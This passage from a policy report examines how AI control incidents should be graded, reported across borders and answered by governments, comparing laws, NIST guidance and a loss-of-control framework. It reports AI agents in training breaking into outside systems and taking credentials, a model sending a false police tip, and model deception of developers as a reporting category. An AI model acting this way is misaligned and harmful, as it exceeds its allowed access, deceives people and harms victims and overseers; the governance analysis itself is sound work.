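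Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They compare losses with a normal level, or baseline, and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and then setting tolerances. For example, a rule might trigger an alert if OpenAI's figure rose from 0.07 to 0.09 percent and stayed there for four weeks. At ChatGPT's size, that increase would be about 140,000 more people a week.

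The tolerance doesn't show that existing harm is acceptable. A company that starts with a bad record gets a generous baseline, and slow deterioration can go unnoticed if the baseline moves with it. Regulators would need to set a fixed upper limit as well as watch for changes. At present, each developer effectively chooses its own limit.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), a short summary of the project, recommends starting with working definitions and improving them through use, rather than postponing triggers until the definitions are perfect. This seems right for events such as a break-in, which officials can recognise without a new theory of harm, but less obviously right for psychological harm, where a poor measure could set the wrong baseline for years.

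### What existing laws count as serious

Three laws show the range of possible thresholds: the AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. The table follows Gomez and colleagues' account of the thresholds.

| | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California's SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
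| Name of the event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Major incident |
| What qualifies | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Access to or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; certain deception of the developer by its model | Effect on a critical service, together with numerical thresholds |
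| Numbers | None beyond a single death | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Examples: over 10 percent of clients or 100,000 clients; over 24 hours; two or more member states; over €100,000 |
| Can it apply before harm? | Only for fundamental rights | Only for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | No: the effect on the service must have occurred |
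| Does it add up related events? | No | No | Yes, within six months |

In California, a single injury is reportable if it results from a loss of control, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk don't apply to every report. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that was already public in a similar form.

Gomez and colleagues cite the wrong part of SB 53 for the developer's duty to report incidents. They place it in section 1107 of the Labor Code, but that section opens a separate chapter under which employees make reports, as the law's confidentiality provisions show. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), puts the chapter on developers in the Business and Professions Code, with definitions in section 22757.11 and incident reporting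 in section 22757.13.

The paraphrase of the law also varies. In most passages, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but one passage also counts property damage. The table uses the narrower version, which would leave out a theft where the stolen model was used to empty bank accounts without physically hurting anyone.

DORA's numerical thresholds are the easiest to apply, mainly because a bank knows how many clients it has and how long its service has been down. An AI developer doesn't know how many people its model has harmed. AI rules based on this approach would need to use quantities a developer can measure, such as the number of outside systems its agent entered, the credentials it took and the hours it ran without supervision. DORA also deals with incidents that have already affected a service. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers incidents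 that "could cause" severe disruption, which makes it a better model for early warning.

Based on the public facts, the Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under the law in California, OpenAI's home state. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A comparable breach of a European health portal might count as a violation of fundamental rights under the AI Act, but lawyers would have to decide that.

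### The Medicare breach as an illustration

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government used the eight criteria. The illustration below applies them to the public facts as if an official had assessed the break-in on 12 August, when OpenAI already knew about it.

AI was clearly involved, and no exclusion applies. Loss of control is the only immediate trigger in question, because the case didn't involve weapons or stolen weights. Gomez and colleagues answered "no" for the coding agent because its developer could still have intervened. The same reasoning gives "no" here, since the run had finished. But OpenAI didn't know about the break-in while it was under way, so it could hardly have confirmed then that it could stop it.

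The search for patterns is harder. Agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks after the break-in at Services Australia, a gap that falls within all the time windows. If the official decided that both incidents came from the same tendency in OpenAI's models, they would count as one cluster with harm in Australia and the United States, which would trigger escalation under the rule on spread.

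If the official treats the Medicare breach separately, they might rate its harm to privacy or security at level 2 or 3, because the agent copied internal files and credentials. Gomez and colleagues gave the same rating to the Moltbook exposure, which involved about 1.5 million access tokens. Harm from the Medicare breach was confirmed only in Australia. Some of it may be permanent, but the breach was no longer spreading and had no known consequences in other countries.

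Under the last criterion, the incident warrants an alert. The agent was inside a system connected with a national health scheme and could plausibly have done level 4 harm. Other developers' agents had also broken into outside systems, so the failure wasn't unique to OpenAI.

The most important missing fact is whether the agent read anyone's medical records. OpenAI says it found no evidence of this, but its first email was wrong about credentials. If the agent copied thousands of patients' records, an official could reasonably rate the harm at level 4 and escalate.

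The date of the assessment also changes the result. An official who had known about the break-in on 19 June would have seen an ongoing incident coming from abroad and would probably have needed help from OpenAI in the United States to stop the agent, which meets the conditions for escalation. By August, the same incident qualified only as an alert because nobody had noticed it in time. To avoid rewarding slow detection, officials could assess an incident as it stood at its worst.

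This example also shows a flaw in counting only the countries that suffered harm. When an American company's agent breaks into an Australian server, the confirmed harm is in one country, but Australia needs information that only the Americans have. It would be simpler to treat any unauthorised entry into a system in another country as cross-border from the start.

### False alarms and missed events

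A lower threshold catches more of the serious incidents but also produces more false alarms, and the numbers can grow quickly. In a hypothetical year with 10,000 AI incidents, rated by severity alone, 9,000 are at level 1, 900 at level 2, 90 at level 3, nine at level 4 and one at level 5. Of these, 25 need attention from another country: the one at level 5, six at level 4, nine at level 3 and nine at level 2.

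| Lowest level that triggers an alert | Alerts a year | Useful alerts | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 16 | 84 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 25 | 975 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from level 4 to level 3 adds 90 alerts and catches nine more events, so one in ten of the added alerts is useful. Lowering it again to level 2 catches another nine events but adds 900 alerts, of which only one in a hundred is useful.

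An alert is worth sending when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the alert is useful, *L* is the loss that a useful alert prevents and *c* is the cost of handling it. If handling costs $2,000, a level 3 alert is worth sending if a useful one prevents a loss of more than $20,000. For a level 2 alert, the threshold is $200,000. Even $200,000 seems low for the loss from a serious break-in at a hospital or a power company.

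The calculation favours fairly low thresholds, but it leaves out how people react to false alarms. An office that receives three alerts a day, nearly all of them unimportant, may start reading them the way Services Australia read its inbox. Each further alert then adds to the risk that someone overlooks an important one.

Separating alerts from escalations helps because officials can share information easily and reserve joint responses for a few cases. In 2018, humanitarian agencies simplified their own system by replacing three levels of emergency with a single decision on whether to increase their response. Fewer categories leave less to argue about, but an AI protocol has a greater need for a middle option, since in many incidents other countries will only need to check their own systems.

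Officials will also see every unnecessary alert but may never learn of an event that nobody reported, so there will tend to be pressure to raise the threshold. A yearly review could correct for this by checking whether any of a random sample of incidents below the threshold should have been reported to other countries.

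## How would a warning travel from a company to a foreign government?

Suppose a company in California is training an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers of a hospital in Chile. Before the American side can warn the Chilean government, someone at the company has to notice, and the company has to tell an American authority. Officials there have to work out what happened, and then the United States has to tell Chile. Chile's reply then has to reach the company, which may still be trying to find out what its agent did.

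As of late 2026, a few laws require companies to report some incidents to a domestic authority. Almost no rules cover how a warning would then reach a foreign government.

The company should also call the hospital directly, because that is faster. But a night receptionist has good reason to distrust a stranger who claims their company's software has broken in, and the hospital can't warn every other hospital that runs the same system. A warning from a known government office is easier to believe, and the Chilean government can pass it on to victims nobody has identified yet.

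### Inside the company

At first only the company has the information, perhaps only in a log that no person has read. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Painter attributed this to the volume of data.

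Automated monitors miss things. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of incidents at generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. Those were commercial services rather than test environments, so the figure may not carry over. But an outsider can hardly report an agent that nobody outside has noticed. Anthropic said that one of its models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that 72 days passed before anyone detected it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

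After an engineer notices a problem, the warning has to reach someone who can stop the agent and call a government. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. In their table, six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems, and four clearly describe a way for staff to escalate a concern or blow the whistle. Companies may have better arrangements than they publish. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which helps when a manager doesn't want to hear about a problem but not when the manager fails to understand the alert, as happened at OpenAI in early July.

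### From the company to an authority at home

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Can or must the recipient tell other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Must tell the European Commission; may share with non-EU regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
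| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | May share on the same terms; no duty outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | May tell the US federal government; no provision for other countries |
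| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, since November 2025 | Network operators | Cyberspace or sector authorities, depending on the operator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others, if the incident is serious enough | No duty; reports go up to national authorities |

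China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they come from cybersecurity rules written for organisations whose own networks have suffered an incident. Those rules might not cover a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a server abroad but whose own systems were unharmed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to developers who offer services to the public and require them to report illegal content, but they set no deadline in hours.

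Article 73 has a similar mismatch because it covers finished systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. The Code of Practice is a closer fit for a general-purpose model in training. It allows for a short first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The two states now require companies to report the same incidents but set different deadlines. A company in both states would have three days to tell New York about an incident and fifteen to tell California, and would probably tell both at once.

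In the Chilean case, as with the Medicare breach, the company might not have to report to California if nobody was injured. If the agent shut down a ward and a patient died, the 15-day deadline would apply, starting on the day the company discovered the incident. The EU's deadlines also start when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company that is slow to detect an incident therefore gets just as long to report it under either law, which is fair to honest companies but rewards those that don't look very hard.

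### The gap in American federal law

Most frontier developers outside China are American, so US federal law matters more than any state's law. As of mid-November 2026, federal law appears to impose no general duty on developers to report control incidents.

The closest equivalent is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which would require organisations that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency. But the duty depends on a final rule, which CISA sent to the White House on 1 October and which was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, private companies report voluntarily.

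Even the finished rule may not help much here, because Congress designed the Act around reporting by victims. If an AI model broke into an American hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that trained the model might not have to unless its own systems were affected. The Act does not cover a hospital in Chile.

Congress has considered rules aimed more directly at AI. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI flaws to the national vulnerability database and look into voluntary incident reporting. It lapsed at the end of that Congress. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The bill would cover several frontier developers, but their reports would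 go to the Pentagon, which is unlikely to warn a foreign government such as Chile's.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Press accounts describe commitments on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, none of which requires the companies to warn another government.

### The guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which three American agencies issued on 16 October, is the first federal text written for this kind of event. The three are NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. An executive order required agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's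 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The agencies wrote ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The agencies define a control incident as an "uninstructed" breach, one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. They explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A break-in can be both kinds of incident, but an agent that makes an unauthorised bank transfer or moves a robot arm without permission also causes a control incident, even if it hacks nothing.

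If a criminal hides an instruction on a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the agent's action as instructed. This distinction is useful to engineers, who need to know whether the model acted on its own or someone hijacked it, but less useful to the hospital, which has an intruder either way and may wait weeks for the company to establish the cause. A rule for cross-border warnings should probably cover both cases.

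The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This is narrower than the usual meaning of a near miss, which depends on harm. An agent that steals a hospital's passwords and never uses them has harmed nobody, but under the guidance it has already caused a control incident, not just a near miss. The agencies' definition therefore applies before harm occurs, unlike most of the laws in the table.

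Much of the advice is practical. Developers should give agents only the access they need, route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also agree on severity scores in advance, run drills, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel takes little to set up, and the hospital's technicians could use it if they noticed the agent first.

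National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the three reporting practices more fully. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' technicians. They should meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. After that, they can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and to a matching centre at the NSA. Those reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it broke into. Finally, developers should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

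The guidance provides a definition, a sender and named recipients. It leaves a common severity score to future work, and the published summaries mention neither a fixed deadline for the voluntary reports nor any foreign recipient. The company in California could follow all ten practices and tell the hospital and both centres, and the Chilean government might still receive no warning.

In TechRadar, an executive at a company that sells security products complains that the document neglects victims. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and estimates the true number at more than 80. He has a commercial interest in a high figure. His complaint is also a little unfair, since the agencies do ask developers to notify victims, but he is right that they don't say what victims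 should do once notified.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire some force. The lawyers at National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and expect the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. A court might not excuse a company that took a month to tell a victim just because the guidance was voluntary.

### From one government to another

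California's emergency office must review the reports it receives and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it has no instructions about warning Chile. The federal government may contact the Chilean government, but no AI law requires it to or makes a particular department responsible. The company could report on day 15, and each office after that could take another month, without anyone breaking a rule.

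The EU has gone slightly further. Article 73 requires a national authority to notify the Commission immediately, so news of an incident in Spain should reach officials outside Spain. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that protects it. A foreign government that wants European warnings about AI would therefore benefit from negotiating such an agreement in advance.

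Existing cyber channels could carry some of these warnings. Many countries have a national computer emergency team, and these teams regularly send each other technical warnings. CISA already collects incident reports partly so that it can warn other potential targets, and in November it changed its form to make related attacks easier to spot. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) explains that the new questions use terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can compare reports. If two hospitals described the same agent in the same terms, analysts might find that the same intruder had attacked both. But CISA describes the purpose as strengthening the nation's defence, and foreign victims would benefit only if somebody decided to tell them.

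### Back to the company

The hospital's logs may show when the agent arrived and whether it is still there, which the company needs to know to be sure it has shut everything down. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by sharing what each had found. If messages had to pass through two governments, each question and answer could take days.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority. The laws in the table mostly cover incident reporting, so they include little about replying to the company. An authority that receives a report generally has no duty to tell it what the victim found.

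Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving the first report give the incident a number, which everybody would use in later messages. The hospital, the two governments and the company could then add to the same file. Putting the technicians on both sides in direct contact within hours, and sending the governments copies, would be better still. That would require a clause allowing it and somebody on each side with the authority to approve it.

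### Two reporting frameworks that don't carry warnings

The OECD has published a common format for AI incident reports, with 29 criteria. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the form covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted, and who suffered harm, with categories such as children, businesses and trade unions. It also records whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it, and it separates misuse from human error and overreliance.

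An engineer dealing with an out-of-control AI agent in a hospital can't answer most of these questions, which are better suited to comparing many incidents across countries. The OECD designed the form as a benchmark that countries can adapt to their own laws, so it creates no duty to file a report and names no office to receive one. The OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in news reports, so it won't include a control incident known only to a developer.

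The G7's Hiroshima questionnaire covers company practices, including risk assessment, information security, governance and incident management, and labels for AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Readers can learn from the responses whether a company has a process for handling incidents, but not whether an incident is happening.

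A warning system could still use both frameworks. Officials could borrow the OECD's categories for the final report, written weeks later, and the Hiroshima questionnaire could include a field where each company lists the telephone number that foreign governments should call.

### Format, causes and near misses

Jason Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. The same idea clears up much of the confusion about AI reports. A warning has to be short and early, a report meant to teach engineers has to be complete, and a report for a regulator has to identify who was responsible. A single form for all these purposes will be too long for an engineer handling an urgent warning in the middle of the night.

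Sidhu and colleagues find that current forms differ because nobody has settled what they are for. With the European Commission's templates, a company reports early on what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. The OECD's format and one from Georgetown University call for detailed causal categories at the start. The Commission's approach is better for a warning, because a company rarely knows on the first day whether the fault was in the training, the sandbox or the instructions, and the hospital can change its passwords without knowing.

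Sidhu and colleagues note that an incident's "end date" could mean the day the company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped. For the hospital, these could be weeks apart, because an agent can leave behind a hidden way back in. The paper's reporting template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, which means the company's system, not the victim's. More helpfully, the template requires reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. OpenAI's email to Australia would have held up better if it had marked the question about stolen credentials as unknown.

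It is also unsettled how to count incidents. If several hundred copies of an agent attack one company, that could be one incident or several hundred. If the same model later breaks into a second company, that could be a new incident or a continuation of the first. The count hardly matters to the first victim, but it matters to an official who has to decide whether a pattern exists.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries collect them routinely. Some researchers want to require companies to report every near miss, while others worry that this would overwhelm the authorities with paperwork. The October guidance invites near-miss reports without requiring them. Voluntary data is biased, since the companies that report most may only be the most careful. It would still give officials some cases to learn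 from, and they could later require reports of the most common kinds.

The Sidhu paper discusses monitoring only for systems already in use, and the template accordingly has boxes for facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis. But the break-ins at Services Australia and Hugging Face came from models in training or testing. The template also has no separate field for the country affected or for what the recipient should do next. It is a sensible starting point for a follow-up report, but a first warning needs different fields.

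Participants at NIST's May workshop asked for common formats and for contracts that specify who must notify whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about the resulting report, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a two-part update of its main incident guide, with one part on attacks on AI systems and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. These plans concern American practice, but other countries often copy NIST's documents.

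### What a company risks by reporting

A company's lawyers will have at least three objections to a quick warning, and all of them are reasonable.

Companies will worry about trade secrets. A full transcript of what an agent did may reveal how the company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. Confidential channels help reduce this risk. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The first warning can also leave out most of the sensitive material, as reports of nuclear accidents do.

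Liability is a harder problem because a message that begins "our agent broke into your system" reads like a confession, and the company may have to send it before anyone has checked the facts. National Law Review notes that the October guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The guidance also calls for developers to keep model weights, logs and rejected actions, which a plaintiff could later demand. The article suggests having counsel direct the investigation where appropriate, which protects the company but could easily slow the warning down.

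Aviation offers a better remedy, which protects records but not conduct. The 2022 cyber reporting Act works similarly. A required report, and drafts written only to prepare it, can't serve as evidence in court, but a plaintiff can still prove the same facts from other records. It is less clear what protects a voluntary report to CAISSI about a control incident. An American statute also can't bind a judge in Chile, so governments would need to promise each other not to use a warning as evidence against its sender. Without that promise, the company's safest course is to tell only its own government, which leaves Chile dependent on someone else for the warning.

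The remaining worry is unpatched vulnerabilities. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used hospital software, everyone who reads the warning learns where to look for it. Security researchers already handle this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The same approach would work here if the delay applied only to publication. The hospital and the maker should be told at once, other governments should get enough detail to protect their own hospitals, and the public can wait for the details until a patch exists.

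This answer is incomplete, because even "Disconnect your scheduling server" hints at where the flaw lies, and a secret that forty governments share won't last 90 days. Some recipients might also want to use the flaw themselves. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese company that put those details in a warning to Chile could break the law, so it would have to describe the affected system and leave out the flaw.

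### A first notice

CISA estimates that its incident form takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete, and a first warning should take less. The invented example below borrows its numbered follow-ups and its "known", "estimated" and "unknown" labels from Sidhu and colleagues. Its sharing label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes that security teams use to show how widely a message may be shared. "Amber" limits the message to people who need to know, either in the recipient's organisation or among those it serves.

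| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice | First notice, incident 2027-014; next update within 12 hours |
| From and to | Duty officer, US contact point, to duty officer, Chilean contact point; copies to the hospital and the developer |
| Sent | 3 March 2027, 06:40 UTC |
| Sharing | Amber; no publication before 10 March without a call to the sender |
| What happened | An AI agent in training at a US company entered a hospital's computers without permission. Nobody instructed it to. |
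| Where | Patient scheduling server, Hospital X, Valparaíso; network address attached |
| When | Entered 2 March, 22:15 UTC (known); last seen 3 March, 04:50 UTC (estimated) |
| Still active? | The company has stopped the agent (known); the agent may have left a way back in (unknown) |
| Taken or changed | Two staff passwords (known); patient records (unknown) |
| Do this now | Disconnect the server, replace both passwords, keep the logs |
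| Call back | Company engineer and US duty officer, both available at any hour; numbers attached |

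## What could governments do once they are warned?

The hospital can take all the steps requested in the invented notice to Chile itself. The Chilean government may also want the company to switch off the model, the data centre to suspend the servers it runs on, and the US government to confirm that nobody meant to attack. These are all in other countries, so the Chilean government can ask them to act but cannot order them to.

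Under international law, a state may pass some laws about what foreigners do abroad, but its officials can't enforce them on another state's territory without that state's permission. At home, they can fine a foreign company that has money or customers there, or block its service, but neither is quick.

### Who can order what

The table describes the usual position, and national laws vary.

| Action | Who carries it out | Who can order it | Does the order reach abroad? |
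|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or withdraw a model | The developer | A government whose law allows it; the European Commission within the EU market | Only through a company's business in that market |
| Suspend a user's account | The developer or platform | A court or regulator, depending on the country | Only if the company has a presence there or agrees |
| Suspend computing services | The cloud company or data centre | The country where the machines are, if its law allows | No, but the suspended machines stop affecting other countries |
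| Isolate affected systems | The victim | The victim's government, usually only for vital services | No |
| Patch a flaw | The software's maker writes the patch and each owner installs it | Governments for their own agencies, and sometimes for vital services | The patch does, but not the order |
| Warn the public | Any government or company | Each government for itself | People abroad may read it, but it binds nobody |
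| Assure other states that no attack is intended | Leaders, diplomats or military officers | Each government for itself | Yes, if the other side believes it |

The developer can usually act fastest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the developer's options, including cutting off access, limiting what agents may do and returning to an earlier version known to be safe. Because the developer runs the model, it can do these things for users in every country at once. It has no such control over copies that others hold, so nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download.

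Government orders have less reach. The European Commission can request withdrawal from the European market, but the agents behind the 2026 break-ins were not on sale. China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow the cyberspace authorities to have technical measures taken against a foreign service that breaks them, which protects users in China but does not stop the model elsewhere. In the United States, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch a flaw, but it can only advise a private hospital to do so.

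The country that hosts the data centre is in a stronger position, since its officials can visit the site. But they may know nothing about the model and have no dispute with the customer, and shutting down the data centre also cuts off its other users.

Reassurance requires the least effort, though it may be the hardest response to make credible. An attacker would also say "our company's agent did this by accident". The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. A government's assurance about an AI agent would likewise be easier to believe if the government had already stopped the agent and offered the logs to the victim's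 technicians.

### Matching the response to the danger

Unlike suspending one account, shutting down part of a country's network could do more damage than the incident itself, so governments need a framework for deciding when to do it. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes one in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It covers events in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, a definition taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The framework sorts events in four steps.

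1. Could people regain control? If that is impossible, a response plan won't help, and only earlier preparation could have. If it is possible but extremely costly, officials need a plan.
2. Is the loss of control accidental or adversarial? In an accidental case, it comes from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them. In an adversarial case, an AI system is intentionally working against human control.
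3. Which kind of measure fits? Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which are automatic, set up in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading after a steep fall. Adversarial cases call for escalating measures. Officials authorise each one deliberately, at higher and higher levels of government, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.
4. How severe is the incident? The answer puts it in one of three classes.

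| Class | Circuit breakers for accidental cases | Escalating measures for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure; at most one data centre | Automatic stop switches; points at which a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns under regulators' powers; separation of national networks | Network shutdowns; denial of computing power; a coordinated international response |
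| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

After containing an incident, responders have to remove its cause before they restore anything, or the same incident could happen again. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" first.

Under the framework's rule for moving up a class, the damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. This is sensible as a rule of proportion, but officials who wait for that much damage will act late, and the rule doesn't account for the chance that the warning is wrong. A fuller version would compare the cost of the measure, *K*, with the harm it would prevent on average, *psL*, where *p* is the chance that the warning is correct, *s* is the chance that the measure works and *L* is the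 harm still to come. For example, if closing a group of data centres costs $300 million and has a 50 percent chance of preventing $2 billion in harm, and officials are 40 percent sure of the warning, closing them prevents $400 million of harm on average and is worth doing. If officials are only 25 percent sure, it prevents $250 million on average, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth doing.

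The decision in this example depends on how sure officials are, but Gruetzemacher places detection and verification, the steps that would make them surer, outside the framework's scope. The paper also lists several other limitations. It doesn't address geopolitics or explain how countries would coordinate, although it accepts that no single nation could manage a widespread incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. The boundaries between the classes are unclear. The paper also doesn't explain how responders would tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one while it was happening, and the choice of measures depends on that.

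The paper also has problems that it doesn't list. It warns that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be disastrous, yet its summary table puts international shutdowns under Class 2. Its definition covers only events where regaining control is extremely costly, but Class 0 includes events that a developer can easily stop. OpenAI could stop its test runs once it understood what was happening, so the 2026 break-ins are either Class 0 or outside the framework. The paper is a preliminary guide to events much worse than any government has yet faced.

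Its account of resilience is more immediately useful. Gruetzemacher describes two forms. One keeps human control possible, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down large power systems and that nobody can override the switch through a computer. The other uses reserves of food, medicine and electricity to reduce the harm that the response itself would do, which lowers *K* in the formula. If backup arrangements cut the cost of closing the data centres from $300 million to $200 million, officials could justify closing them at 25 percent confidence. These preparations would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government needn't be convinced about loss of control to pay for them.

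### National emergency plans

In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors write that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They say its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

China's *National Emergency Response Plan* (国家突发事件总体应急预案), issued by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, mentions AI security once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor. Its list of emergencies includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, but not AI incidents. A break-in to a computer system by an AI agent would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, and the Cyberspace Administration would then coordinate the response. The plan doesn't specify how to classify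 other AI emergencies.

The plan grades natural disasters, accidents and public health events as particularly major, major, relatively large or general. Provincial authorities normally lead the response to the top two grades, cities to the third and counties to the fourth, and the central government can set up a national command when necessary. Colour-coded alerts, from red to blue, are a separate scale. Officials use the colours before a foreseeable event and the response levels once it has happened (Gong, 2025, *China's 4-tier emergency response system*).

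Two of the plan's rules would suit AI incidents in any country. Officials must immediately report any event that might become major, whatever its current grade, and must raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events. Both rules let officials act on how severe an event could become, which a fixed severity threshold doesn't allow. The published text contains no procedure for warning other governments.

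China's four phases of emergency management come from a law whose 2024 revision, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), has chapters on prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued a guide that applies a similar sequence to AI. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks their severity partly by the importance of the service and the size of the business losses. In Digital Policy Alert's summary, the guide's last phase is "review and improvement" rather than the law's recovery and reconstruction.

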